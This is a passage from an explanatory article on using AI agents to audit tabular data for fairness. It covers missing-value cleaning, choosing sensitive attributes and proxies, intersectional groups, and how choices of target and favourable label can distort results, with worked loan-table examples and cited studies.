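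Li, Ma and colleagues also had another language model, o3-mini, grade the agents' work from their logs. For most aspects, its grades were within about six points of human graders' on a 100-point scale. For tool use by the agent that had no measuring tools, its grades were higher than the humans' by 31.8 points on GPT-4o runs and 24.6 on Llama runs. A favourable grade from a model is therefore a poor substitute for reading the log.

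### How cleaning changes the gap

Before BiasInspector measures anything, one of its tools "cleans" missing values from the columns the agent names. The tool's description does not specify whether it deletes the affected rows or fills the gaps, although the choice can make a large difference.

If 20 of the 100 women in the loan table left their income blank and the lender refused all 20, an agent that drops incomplete rows keeps 80 women, 30 of them with loans. The women's approval rate rises from 30% to 37.5%, and the gap between women and men falls from 0.20 to 0.125. If the 20 blanks had belonged to women who got loans, dropping those rows would lower the rate to 12.5% and widen the gap to 0.375. The lender's decisions are the same in all three calculations. Filling in the missing incomes would keep every row and leave the approval gap at 0.20, but it would affect what a model later learns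 about income.

Statisticians distinguish three reasons for a blank. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, give the standard definitions:

- *Missing completely at random*: the blanks have nothing to do with the data, as when a clerk loses a random batch of forms.
- *Missing at random*, a confusing name: the chance of a blank depends on something the table does contain, for example if women leave income blank more often than men.
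- *Missing not at random*: the chance depends on the missing value itself, for example if people with low incomes prefer not to state them.

An agent can easily check whether blanks are more common among women, but it cannot rule out the last possibility from the table alone, because that would require the missing incomes.

The largest study of automated cleaning and fairness predates audit agents. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, a 2023 conference paper extended in 2024, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues trained and evaluated 26,400 models on five datasets, including Adult and German Credit. They found that missing values were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of the six combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute that they could compare. They then applied routine repairs and checked whether the repairs made the models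 significantly more or less fair.

They used two fairness measures: equal opportunity and predictive parity, the sufficiency measure that showed no disparity on the loan table. With groups defined by one attribute, the results were:

| Automated repair | Equal opportunity better / worse | Predictive parity better / worse | Accuracy worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing values | 14.8% / 37.0% | 30.6% / 22.2% | 13.0% |
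| Replacing outliers | 3.7% / 48.7% | 14.8% / 23.8% | 47.6% |
| Flipping suspect labels | 81.0% / 4.8% | 33.3% / 47.6% | 23.8% |

(The percentages are shares of the tested configurations. In the rest, fairness did not change significantly. The last row covers only 21 configurations.)

There is little reason to replace outliers with the column's mean, median or most common value, because an unusual value, such as an unusual income, is often real. One popular rule flags any value that falls outside the middle half of the values by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the span of that middle half). Repairs that used this rule worsened fairness in half the configurations, compared with a quarter for a rule based on standard deviations. Guha and colleagues think this is probably because the interquartile rule wrongly flags many records.

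Whether cleaning missing values and labels makes a model fairer depends on the fairness measure. Compared with training only on complete rows, filling in missing values harmed equal opportunity more often than it helped, but helped predictive parity more often than it harmed it. When Guha and colleagues compared groups defined by two attributes, such as Black women and white men, filling in missing values improved equal opportunity slightly more often than it worsened it (27.8% against 22.2%). An agent that cleans the data before anyone has chosen the groups and the measure therefore inadvertently makes part of the fairness decision.

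Some cells are correctly left blank. In one census table in the study, occupation is empty for people under 18 because the question does not apply to them. Filling in the most common occupation would falsely record that they have jobs. A separate "missing" category avoids this error, and for categorical columns it improved fairness more often than the alternatives did.

Later work has not produced a safe default for handling blanks. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) favoured filling them in over deleting rows, for a good trade-off between performance and fairness, and called ignoring blanks "a rather ugly practice". Bhatti and colleagues, in a paper revised in February 2026, created many blanks in three standard datasets and compared deletion with several simple ways of filling in one value per blank. Deletion gave the highest fairness on average. It made no significant difference which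 of the three reasons lay behind the blanks, but the effect of a cleaning method often depended on the type of model trained afterwards.

I think the disagreement is a reason to measure each time. Bhatti and colleagues point out that rows with missing values may show a small gap only because few people in either group got the favourable outcome, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. Approval rates of 3% and 5% differ by only 0.02, yet their ratio is 0.60, the same as in the loan table. Rows also cannot be deleted once a model is in use, because an applicant who leaves income blank still needs an answer.

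### What agents do with a damaged table

Agents that write their own code tend to delete flawed data whether or not deletion suits the table. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted errors in up to 10% of the rows of clean tables: blanks, placeholders such as 9999, outliers, inconsistent formats, and contradictions such as an end time before the start time. They then asked questions that a model could answer correctly only if it dealt with the errors. The instructions told every model to look out for all five kinds.

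With a tool for running Python, OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question about the clean tables correctly, but it got only 50.9% right when values were missing, 54.7% with placeholders and 41.1% with contradictions. With missing values, GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1% to 37.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell less, from 84.9% to 73.6%. These models date from the first half of 2025, and current ones surely do better. Gu and colleagues saw models apply generic routines, such as dropping every incomplete row, without identifying what was wrong. o4-mini succeeded 67.6% of the time when dropping rows was the right repair, but 44.8% of the time when it should have worked out the value from other cells, such as a missing body mass index from height and weight.

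More recent evidence favours using ordinary code to look for errors. Fadlallah (2026), *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, compared seven set-ups on financial, clinical and environmental data, using the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. On data with planted errors, a fixed profiling program reached an F1 score of 0.561, while the best set-up with a language model reached 0.421. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are real errors with the share of real errors that get flagged, and 1 is perfect.) The language-model set-up made no harmful changes, but only because it repaired nothing directly. A stronger model might close the gap, though I see little reason to use a language model for simple checks such as counting missing values.

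Fadlallah's list of permitted actions seems more useful than any of the scores. The agent may repair a value, flag it, preserve it, refer it to a person or reject a proposed repair, and it has to keep the original so that someone can undo the change. These limits matter because current cleaning agents lack effective safeguards against accumulated errors and invented repairs, according to the survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026). Asking a language model to guess missing values is even riskier when the table is private. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) reports good results on public datasets but weaker ones on private data, probably because the models had learned about the public data in training.

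### Checking a profile

A reviewer can catch most of these problems before the agent calculates a single fairness measure. I would ask for the following:

- What one row represents, and whether the same person can appear twice.
- The type and unit of every column, with its smallest, largest and commonest values. Codes that the agent has read as numbers show up here, and so do placeholders such as −1 and 9999.
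- The number of blanks in each column, split by group *and* by outcome. In the example above, a split by sex alone would show 20 blanks among the women but not that the lender had refused all 20.
- What a blank means. Someone who knows how the lender collects its data can often answer this in a minute, and the agent can only guess.
- The number of people in each group before and after cleaning, and a list of the values that the agent changed.
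- The formula, the number of rows and the cut-off behind any label such as "highly biased".

Where many values are missing, the agent should also run the analysis with and without the incomplete rows. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) gives an example from health insurance, where prior authorization means an insurer's approval before treatment. The main analysis kept cases with "Unknown" demographic details, and a second excluded them. The conclusions held for sex, age and socioeconomic status, but the estimates for race and ethnicity varied more and became less certain because fewer cases remained.

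If the two runs disagree, cleaning may not be the cause. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the training and mitigation steps of an automated audit, on four prediction tasks with US census data. The audit then recommended a different mitigation method in 37.3% of comparisons with the complete data. Two runs on complete data with different random seeds disagreed more often, in 53.8% of comparisons. Tomar acknowledges that the two rates are not exactly comparable, because a new seed also changed which rows the audit sampled. Still, a reviewer who wants to know whether cleaning changed a recommendation should first have the agent repeat the audit a few times with the cleaning unchanged.

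## Proposing the sensitive attributes

After profiling a table, an agent has to propose which columns define the groups to compare. The fairness measures it then calculates describe only those groups. If the agent leaves out age, nothing in the finished report will show that a comparison by age is missing.

An agent can look for the columns in four ways, and a system can combine them:

- Matching names. Code compares the headings with a list such as "sex", "gender", "race" and "age". This is quick and repeatable, but it finds only what is on the list. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the German Credit dataset, has German headings: *alter* holds age, *gastarb* marks foreign workers and *famges* combines sex with marital status.
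- Reading descriptions and values. A language model can translate *alter*, and it can often guess what a vaguely named column holds from a few of its values. FairAgent's proposals rest on this kind of reading.
- Retrieving domain literature. The agent looks up which groups have fared badly in the field in question, such as consumer lending or cancer care.
- Testing for proxies. Code checks how well the remaining columns predict a sensitive attribute.

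### Searching the medical literature

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles tested the retrieval approach in March 2026 in *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation*. They built two agents to plan fairness audits of models that detect early-onset colorectal cancer, which occurs before age 50. A "domain expert" agent searches 39 articles and summarises which patients fare worse. Of these, 22 examine disparities and 17 discuss the disease more broadly, so the search has irrelevant material to avoid. A "fairness consultant" agent takes the summary, searches a library of fairness measures, and recommends measures and sensitive attributes.

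Literature of this kind can correct a general assumption. For example, men with early-onset colorectal cancer have worse survival than women, although auditors often expect women to be the disadvantaged sex.

Ionescu and colleagues ran three open models, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 and GPT-OSS 20B and 120B from 2025, 100 times in each of three set-ups. They scored every output by its similarity to a short reference text that experts had reviewed. The mean scores were:

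| | Model alone | Agent without retrieval | Agent with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparities: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.802 |
| – GPT-OSS 20B | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| – GPT-OSS 120B | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| Attributes and measures: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.605 | 0.596 | 0.686 |
| – GPT-OSS 20B | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.725 |
| – GPT-OSS 120B | 0.713 | 0.729 | 0.733 |

Retrieval raised the similarity for disparities in all three models. For attributes and measures, it clearly helped Llama but made no significant difference to GPT-OSS 20B. With GPT-OSS 120B, the agent with retrieval scored 0.02 higher than the model alone but did not score significantly higher than the agent without retrieval. The GPT-OSS 120B agent with retrieval skipped the search in about 15% of runs.

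Ionescu and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned about fairness measures in training. The design may also have limited the gain. The consultant's library contains definitions of measures, so searching it cannot reveal anything about patients. The consultant can get information about the groups only from the other agent's summary or from its own training.

### Why similarity does not show that the columns are right

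The scores are cosine similarities. An embedding model first turns each text into a vector of numbers, as in FairSense-AgentiX, and the similarity of vectors *a* and *b* is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Texts about the same subject tend to score high, even if they disagree on the details.

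A crude version that only counts shared words can score a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose the expert's text is "compare outcomes by sex and race". An agent that writes "compare outcomes by sex and age" shares five of the six words and scores 0.83, even though age is the wrong column. An agent that writes "race and sex define the groups" names both columns correctly but shares only three words and scores 0.50. Real embedding models handle paraphrase far better, but they still summarise the meaning of a whole passage, which one wrong column may change very little.

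The reference text for the consultant agent adds to the problem because it is a single sentence that recommends three fairness measures and mentions the groups (Black, Hispanic and poorer patients, and men) only in its opening clause. An output that names the right measures could therefore score well even if it omits a sensitive column. An agent also might not score higher for proposing insurance status, although the experts' own text on disparities lists insurance among the causes.

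The 100 runs also repeat one question about one disease, so they show how stable the answers are but can't replace tests on 100 different tables. The agents in this experiment never had to pick columns from a table. Ionescu and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is only a proxy for quality and does not directly assess correctness. A better test would have experts mark the sensitive columns in many tables, then count how many of them the agent finds and how many others it wrongly flags.

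### Detecting, then reflecting

In December 2025, Telkamp and Hulsebos ran a test of that sort for privacy in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*. They wanted to find columns that a data owner should protect before publishing a table, which is a related but different problem. A phone number is highly sensitive for privacy but defines no group that an auditor would compare. Sex defines such a group, although it rarely identifies anybody by itself. A privacy tool may even recommend removing a column that a fairness audit needs.

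The method has two steps, *detect* and *reflect*. In the first, a language model reads a column's name and five of its values and assigns the column one of 27 types of personal data, or none. In the second, a model uses the headings and sample rows of the whole table to judge whether each column that was assigned a type is sensitive in that table. An address, for example, may belong to a person or to a company, and the surrounding columns usually show which.

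Telkamp and Hulsebos tried this on 66 tables with 2,061 columns, which they had labelled by hand. *Precision* is the share of flagged columns that are sensitive, and *recall* is the share of sensitive columns that the system flags.

| | Detection only: precision | Detection only: recall | With reflection: precision | With reflection: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud DLP | 0.53 | 0.63 | – | – |
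| Microsoft Presidio | 0.52 | 0.62 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

(Google Cloud DLP and Presidio are widely used detection tools that rely largely on patterns and have no reflection step. The language models date from 2024 and 2025.)

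At the rates measured for Qwen3 14B with reflection, an agent would find 94 of every 100 sensitive columns and wrongly flag about 35 others. That balance is reasonable for a fairness audit because a reviewer can dismiss a bad suggestion in seconds, but a column the agent misses never comes up for discussion. GPT-4o-mini would be a worse choice because it missed more than a third of the sensitive columns, although it made few false suggestions.

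When Telkamp and Hulsebos skipped the detection step and asked about sensitivity with the full table in view, recall fell from 0.94 to 0.89 for Qwen3 14B and from 0.63 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. An audit agent should probably also classify each column before it judges the table as a whole. In its reflection step, it would instead need to ask whose attribute the column describes. "Age" in a loan table might be the age of the applicant, the account or the car that secures the loan.

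Local rules can also help. On tables of humanitarian data, Telkamp and Hulsebos gave the models the relevant country's data-sharing guidelines. GPT-4o-mini's precision rose from 0.47 to 0.69, and it still caught every sensitive table. Qwen3 8B's precision rose from 0.56 to 0.78, but its recall fell from 1.00 to 0.78.

### Groups that the standard list leaves out

Retrieval can only find sensitive attributes that researchers have studied. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 healthcare studies from 2020 to 2024 and found that 66 of them (90%) defined groups by demographic variables, nearly all of which are legally protected. Sex appeared in 67% of the studies, race or ethnicity in 64% and age in 36%. Only 19% used socioeconomic variables such as income or insurance, and 14% used clinical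 ones. No study compared disabled patients with others, although many laws protect disabled people. A language model trained on such papers will probably suggest sex, race and age whatever the table is about.

Mahamadou and colleagues then asked people about three prediction tools at Stanford Health Care. They interviewed 20 patients, clinicians and developers individually and held two focus groups of four patients each. The conversations produced 11 groups that might be at risk:

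- One tool predicts which repeat laboratory tests will show no change, so that doctors can skip them. A clinician worried about patients who restart blood thinners after a bleed, because they need several more days of monitoring even if their results have been stable.
- Another looks for a rare heart condition in electrocardiograms. A developer pointed out that a tracing which suggests disease in most people can be normal in a young Black athlete.
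- The third predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Patients and a clinician raised the case of people with limited English, who may misunderstand their discharge instructions or medication. Not one of the 73 studies had used English proficiency to define a group.

These are mostly concerns rather than measured disparities, and they come from a single health system. Still, there is evidence that demographic comparisons can miss a real problem. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a breast-cancer screening system that performed evenly across race, ethnicity and age but worse for certain imaging and pathological subgroups. Standard lists of sensitive attributes also don't suit every region. Caste may matter in South Asia, and language or rural residence in parts of Africa, but an agent using an American list will not check for any of them.

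Someone who handles the loans could name similar groups for the lender, perhaps self-employed people with irregular incomes or recent immigrants without a credit history. An agent cannot select a column that does not exist, so it should also name relevant groups that the table does not record. Otherwise, if the agent does not mention disability, a reviewer may assume the agent checked it.

### Combined groups

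An agent that finds sex and race may still compare only women with men and then Black people with white people. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *FairLogue*, show how much this can hide. They trained a logistic regression model on health records to predict which patients would have glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis. The true positive rates, meaning the share of surgery patients whom the model identified, were:

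| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| White | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| All patients in the comparison by sex | 0.72 | 0.56 | – |

The gap is 0.08 by race and 0.17 by sex, but 0.33 between white women and white men. The model did somewhat better for men than for women among Black patients, but far better for women than for men among white patients, so the differences partly cancel when averaged. An agent that assumed the model did worst for Black women, because they belong to both of the usual disadvantaged categories, would have checked the wrong group.

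The table is weaker evidence that this model discriminates. Only about 19% of the cohort had surgery, so the rate for each combined group is probably based on a few dozen people at most. Souligne and Subbian also compared the disparities with those produced by randomly shuffling people's group membership, and found them consistent with chance. They warn that this test can miss real bias when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome.

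Small groups can also be left out of the analysis. The comparison by sex covers 835 people, but the four combined groups contain only 785. The other 50 presumably belonged to groups with fewer than 20 members, which were excluded.

An agent can quickly calculate approval rates for every combination of attributes, but when the groups are small, large gaps can appear by chance. Suppose the lender's 200 applicants fall into 20 groups of ten (two sexes, five age bands and two postcodes), and every applicant has the same 40% chance of approval. The approval rate in a group of ten has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 10), or about 0.15. The highest and lowest of 20 such rates typically lie about 3.7 standard deviations apart, a gap of nearly 0.6. The agent should therefore name the combinations it considers important before it calculates any rates, print the number of people beside each result,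 and list the groups it dropped for being too small.

### Where to cut age

Where an agent cuts age into groups can decide whether it finds a disparity at all. Suppose the lender's 80 approvals break down as follows:

| Age | Applicants | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 25–39 | 70 | 32 | 46% |
| 40–59 | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| 60 and over | 30 | 6 | 20% |

If the agent splits applicants by age at 25, the younger group's approval rate is 22 percentage points lower than the older group's. If it splits them at 60, the older group's rate is 24 points lower. If it splits them at 40, both groups have a rate of exactly 40%, and the audit reports no disparity by age, although the lender refuses four in five of its youngest and oldest applicants.

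None of these groupings is wrong in itself, but an agent that tries several may report whichever looks best or worst. A reviewer should first ask for the rates in narrow bands, as in the table above, and then for a reason for the final grouping that does not depend on the result. Racial categories raise the same problem. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a review that found 14 different classification schemes in 60 fairness papers. They also cite a finding that small changes in definition can double a measured disparity.

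### Attributes that the table does not record

When a sensitive attribute is missing, an agent may try to infer it. For race, a well-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the RAND Corporation developed. It combines census figures on surnames and places:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Asian, and that 1% of all white residents and 3% of all Asian residents live in a certain district. Multiplying the percentages gives 0.006 for white and 0.012 for Asian, so the method gives a person with that surname in that district a 67% chance of being Asian. The method assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each racial group.

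*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) recounts that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in 2013 in a case about Ally Financial's lending decisions. BISG works poorly for people who changed their surname after an interracial marriage. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which several models inferred a sensitive attribute with similar accuracy, between 82% and 85%. The experiment found that differences in whom the models misclassified could still distort the measured fairness.

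The loan table shows why. The true gap between women and men is −0.20. If the lender had not recorded sex and an agent inferred it correctly for 85 of the 100 women and 85 of the 100 men, the result would depend on the other 30 people:

| Whom the agent misclassifies | Approval rate, inferred women | Approval rate, inferred men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 typical women and 15 typical men | 33% | 47% | −0.14 |
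| 15 approved women and 15 refused men | 15% | 65% | −0.50 |
| 15 refused women and 15 approved men | 45% | 35% | +0.10 |

Random errors shrink the measured gap between groups, but errors related to the outcome can inflate or even reverse it. Such errors are plausible when a method infers race from where people live. It will tend to misclassify minority applicants in mostly white districts, and if those districts are richer, these applicants may also be more likely to get a loan.

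Inferred attributes may still be accurate enough for mitigation. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* tested six mitigation methods with simulated errors in race and gender, and with real gender-inference models. At reasonable levels of accuracy, the methods produced fairer results than a model without mitigation, and the disparate impact remover was the least sensitive to errors. But the experiment measured fairness using the true attributes, which a lender that has to infer them does not have. An agent should therefore never fill in race or sex without asking. If a person approves the inference, the lender should compare the inferred values with what a sample of applicants say about themselves, and count the errors separately for approved and refused applicants.

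### Proxies

If the table contains the sensitive attribute, ordinary code can do most of the work of finding proxies for it. The agent trains a simple model to predict the attribute from the other columns and checks how much better the model does than guessing. It should test the columns together as well as singly, because postcode, income and occupation may together reveal a good deal about the attribute even if each reveals little.

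If the table does not record race, the code has no race column to predict, so the agent needs outside knowledge, such as the fact that postcode often correlates with race. Language models contain plenty of this knowledge, but it may be mixed with stereotypes.

Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, gave language models the harder task of working out how a sensitive attribute affects an outcome. Causal discovery draws an arrow from each column to the columns it influences, so a path might run from sex to education to income. These paths show the columns through which sex or race affects a decision, though a proxy need not lie on one (a postcode does not cause anyone's race).

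Nobody knows the true arrows in the Adult dataset, so Zanna and Sano generated artificial data with its 15 columns and 28 arrows of their own choosing. Sex and race affect income both directly and through other columns, and age affects it only indirectly. They then added noise and a hidden influence that no column records. Their own hybrid method asks a language model about one pair of columns at a time, choosing pairs partly by statistical association. The results, averaged over four versions of the data, were:

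| Method | Arrows drawn | Precision | Recall | Direct arrows to income from sex, race or age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, every pair | 69 | 0.331 | 0.813 | sex, race and, wrongly, age |
| Language model, column by column | 64 | 0.332 | 0.750 | sex, race and, wrongly, age |
| Hybrid | 17 | 0.792 | 0.464 | sex and race |
| GES (statistics only) | 44 | 0.368 | 0.580 | none |
| PC (statistics only) | 33 | 0.352 | 0.420 | none |

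Two further statistical methods found no direct or indirect path from sex, race or age to income. The language models, used alone, drew more than twice the actual number of arrows. The hybrid looks best, but it found only 13 of the 28 arrows, a recall of 0.464.

Its advantage may also be smaller in practice. For each dataset, Zanna and Sano ran 200 trials to find the settings whose results best matched the true arrows, which an auditor would not know.

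The published rules for the noisy data are also inconsistent about income. The formula for income uses only sex, race, capital gain, years of education and working hours, but the rules list seven more columns as causes, including the survey weight. The answer key's total of 28 arrows apparently includes these seven, so a statistical method that correctly found no direct effect of the survey weight would have lost marks.

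Even so, the statistical methods missed an extreme dependence of income on sex and race. Before noise is added, the formula gives a high income only to people with particular values of both, presumably white men. The rules also derive education from sex, race and native country, so education is a strong proxy for these attributes and probably masked the direct effect of sex and race.

Language models also depend on informative headings. On a medical network of 221 variables with specialised names, the hybrid found only 7.5% of the true arrows, and the column-by-column method found none. A lender's table with headings such as "VAR_17" would be no easier, but headings don't affect a statistical proxy test. It therefore makes sense to run that test wherever the attribute is available and treat the language model's suggestions as leads. Zanna and Sano warn users to check every inferred link against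 domain knowledge, because a false arrow from race to an outcome could prompt an unjustified intervention.

### The "sex" column in German Credit

All four ways of finding a sensitive attribute can lead to the same wrong answer. In German Credit, that answer is to extract sex from the column "Personal status and sex" by keeping "male" or "female" and dropping the rest. The original code table from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets, makes this look easy because it assigns each code to one sex, with entries such as "male : divorced/separated".

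The original code table wrongly described code 2 as female. The code covers both single men and women who are not single, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the corrected data, which refers readers to a 2019 report by Grömping for details. The corrected table also leaves it unclear where widowed women belong. The page therefore states that sex cannot be recovered from the column.

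This affects the group comparison. Suppose 300 customers have code 2, of whom 105 (35%) are bad credit risks. An auditor who trusts the old table would report that 35% of these women are bad risks. But if the 300 are 200 women with 50 bad risks and 100 single men with 55, the true rates are 25% and 55%. Nobody can tell from the data whether that split or some other is correct, and no mitigation method can fix the error.

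A name search would find the word "sex" in the heading, and a language model given the old description would rely on it. Retrieval would probably support the choice, because many researchers continued to extract sex from the column for years after the correction, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*. Le Quy and colleagues, for example, split it into separate columns for sex and marital status. A version for the programming language R, described in R Documentation's *german.credit*, has a "Gender" column that its makers created by dropping the marital status. An agent that loads this version has no sign of the problem. A proxy test would also run without errors, but it would measure how well the other columns predict a faulty label.

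*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* advises treating experiments that use sex from German Credit as "noisy at best". The same caution applies to any test that marks an audit agent correct for choosing sex as a sensitive attribute in this dataset.

A plausibility check might have shown that the old code table was unreliable. The table also reversed the coding for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany in the 1970s appeared to be German. An agent could compare group shares with what a local person would expect, and a single absurd figure is a good reason to distrust the rest of a code table. This check would not have revealed the mixed code for sex, though. To find that, somebody has to trace the column back to its source, which for a private table usually means asking the people who entered the data.

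### A proposal that a reviewer can check

For the lender's table, a useful proposal would look something like this:

| Candidate | What the agent found | What a person has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 100 women, 100 men, no blanks | Whether applicants stated it themselves or staff filled it in |
| Age | In years | Which bands to use, and why |
| Sex combined with age | About ten people in each of the youngest groups | Which combinations are worth reporting |
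| Race | No column, but postcode may be a proxy | Whether to collect it, infer it or leave it out of the audit |
| Disability, first language | No column, no obvious proxy | Whether loan staff have seen these applicants run into difficulty |

An agent whose only instruction is to pick the sensitive columns from the headings would return sex and age and stop there.

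## Choosing the target and the fairness measure

After proposing the groups, an agent has to choose which outcome to compare between them and how to measure the difference. Column names and values help less with these choices than with identifying sensitive attributes. In the loan table, for example, the right target could be "Creditworthy" or "Approved", depending on what the lender plans to do with the result, and the table doesn't include that information.

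### When cost stands in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems use to pick patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The program is meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its target is each patient's medical costs in the following year. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

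An audit that used the cost column would have found little wrong. At every risk score, Black and white patients went on to have roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The program did not use race as an input either. Yet at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. This gap arises because the health system spends $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicts cost accurately underestimates Black patients' needs.

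Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading, because white patients would appear to be the disadvantaged group under statistical parity. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the threshold, so the program selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. For the 3% of patients with the highest scores, the results were:

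| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first and the last.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure, the best known from the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It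 shows how far selection by cost was from selection by illness, but a real model has to predict illness and will fall short of the simulated result. Working with the program's manufacturer, Obermeyer and colleagues tried a target that combined health with cost, which still removed 84% of the bias.

An agent could easily choose the cost column as the target, because insurance records already list cost as a single number, whereas somebody has to construct a measure of health from diagnosis codes. Every later calculation could then be correct but use the wrong target. To catch this, a reviewer can ask what the program is supposed to achieve, then have the agent take people with the same score and compare them on any other column that comes closer to that goal.

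Reviewing individual decisions is a weak substitute for reviewing the choice of target. Doctors at the hospital made many of the enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores.

### Adult's $50,000 cut-off

Even the right column may need a cut-off before a program can treat it as a yes-or-no outcome. The Adult dataset records only whether a person earned more than $50,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the data to its source and found that this cut-off was unusually high. In 1994, the median US income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

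The $50,000 income threshold in the Adult dataset makes models look better for disadvantaged groups than they are. A standard logistic regression model was right about 85% of all people, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. But about 89% of women earned less than $50,000, so a model that predicted this for every woman would be nearly as accurate.

Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset with actual incomes and tried cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000. The size of the disparities changed considerably with the cut-off, and equalizing selection rates lowered accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A method that seems to barely reduce accuracy on Adult may therefore reduce it much more on other data.

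Researchers still use the original version, for example in *FairRF* (2026), a study of software that searches for fairer models. An agent that has learned from such papers may well suggest $50,000 for any income column. The lender would face the same problem if its records gave the number of days each payment was late, because it could set the cut-off for a bad borrower at 30 days or at 90. If no law or business rule fixes the cut-off, the agent should report the gap at several values.

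### Which value is favourable

An agent that assumes the value coded 1 is always the good outcome will get COMPAS backwards, because there it usually means that the defendant reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which lead to two opposite results:

| Value treated as favourable | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference | Ratio |
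|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new offence | 49% | 61% | −0.12 | 0.80 |
| New offence | 51% | 39% | +0.12 | 1.31 |

In the second row, Black defendants appear to have the advantage. The error also changes the size of the gap. If the auditor always divides the lower rate by the higher, as New York City's rules do, the ratio is 0.80 with the correct label and 0.76 with the reversed one. Under the common rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves scrutiny, only the reversed label would lead the auditor to flag a disparity, and it would appear to be against white defendants.

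Reversing the label affects equal opportunity difference differently, by changing which defendants it covers. The measure should compare how often a model correctly predicts that Black and white defendants will not reoffend, among those who did not. With the label reversed, it instead compares how often the model correctly predicts reoffending among those who did reoffend.

The usual assumptions about which group is privileged can also be wrong. In their COMPAS settings, Bellamy and colleagues treat women as the privileged group, presumably because women reoffend less often.

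The favourable label can also depend on how people use the prediction. Chouldechova points out that some risk scores exist to direct help to people likely to reoffend. A high-risk label may be a benefit there, even though the column and the predictions could be the same ones a judge uses to set bail.

Language models sometimes confuse directions. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents test a hypothesis in each of almost 5,000 runs. In under 1% of the analyses, an agent reported that the data supported the hypothesis when the effect pointed the other way, or the reverse. A second, reviewing model did not reliably catch these errors, so Bertran and colleagues corrected them with ordinary code that compared the sign of the estimate with the predicted direction. An audit agent can use the same safeguard if a person first writes down which target value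 is good for the individual.

### One set of decisions, three verdicts

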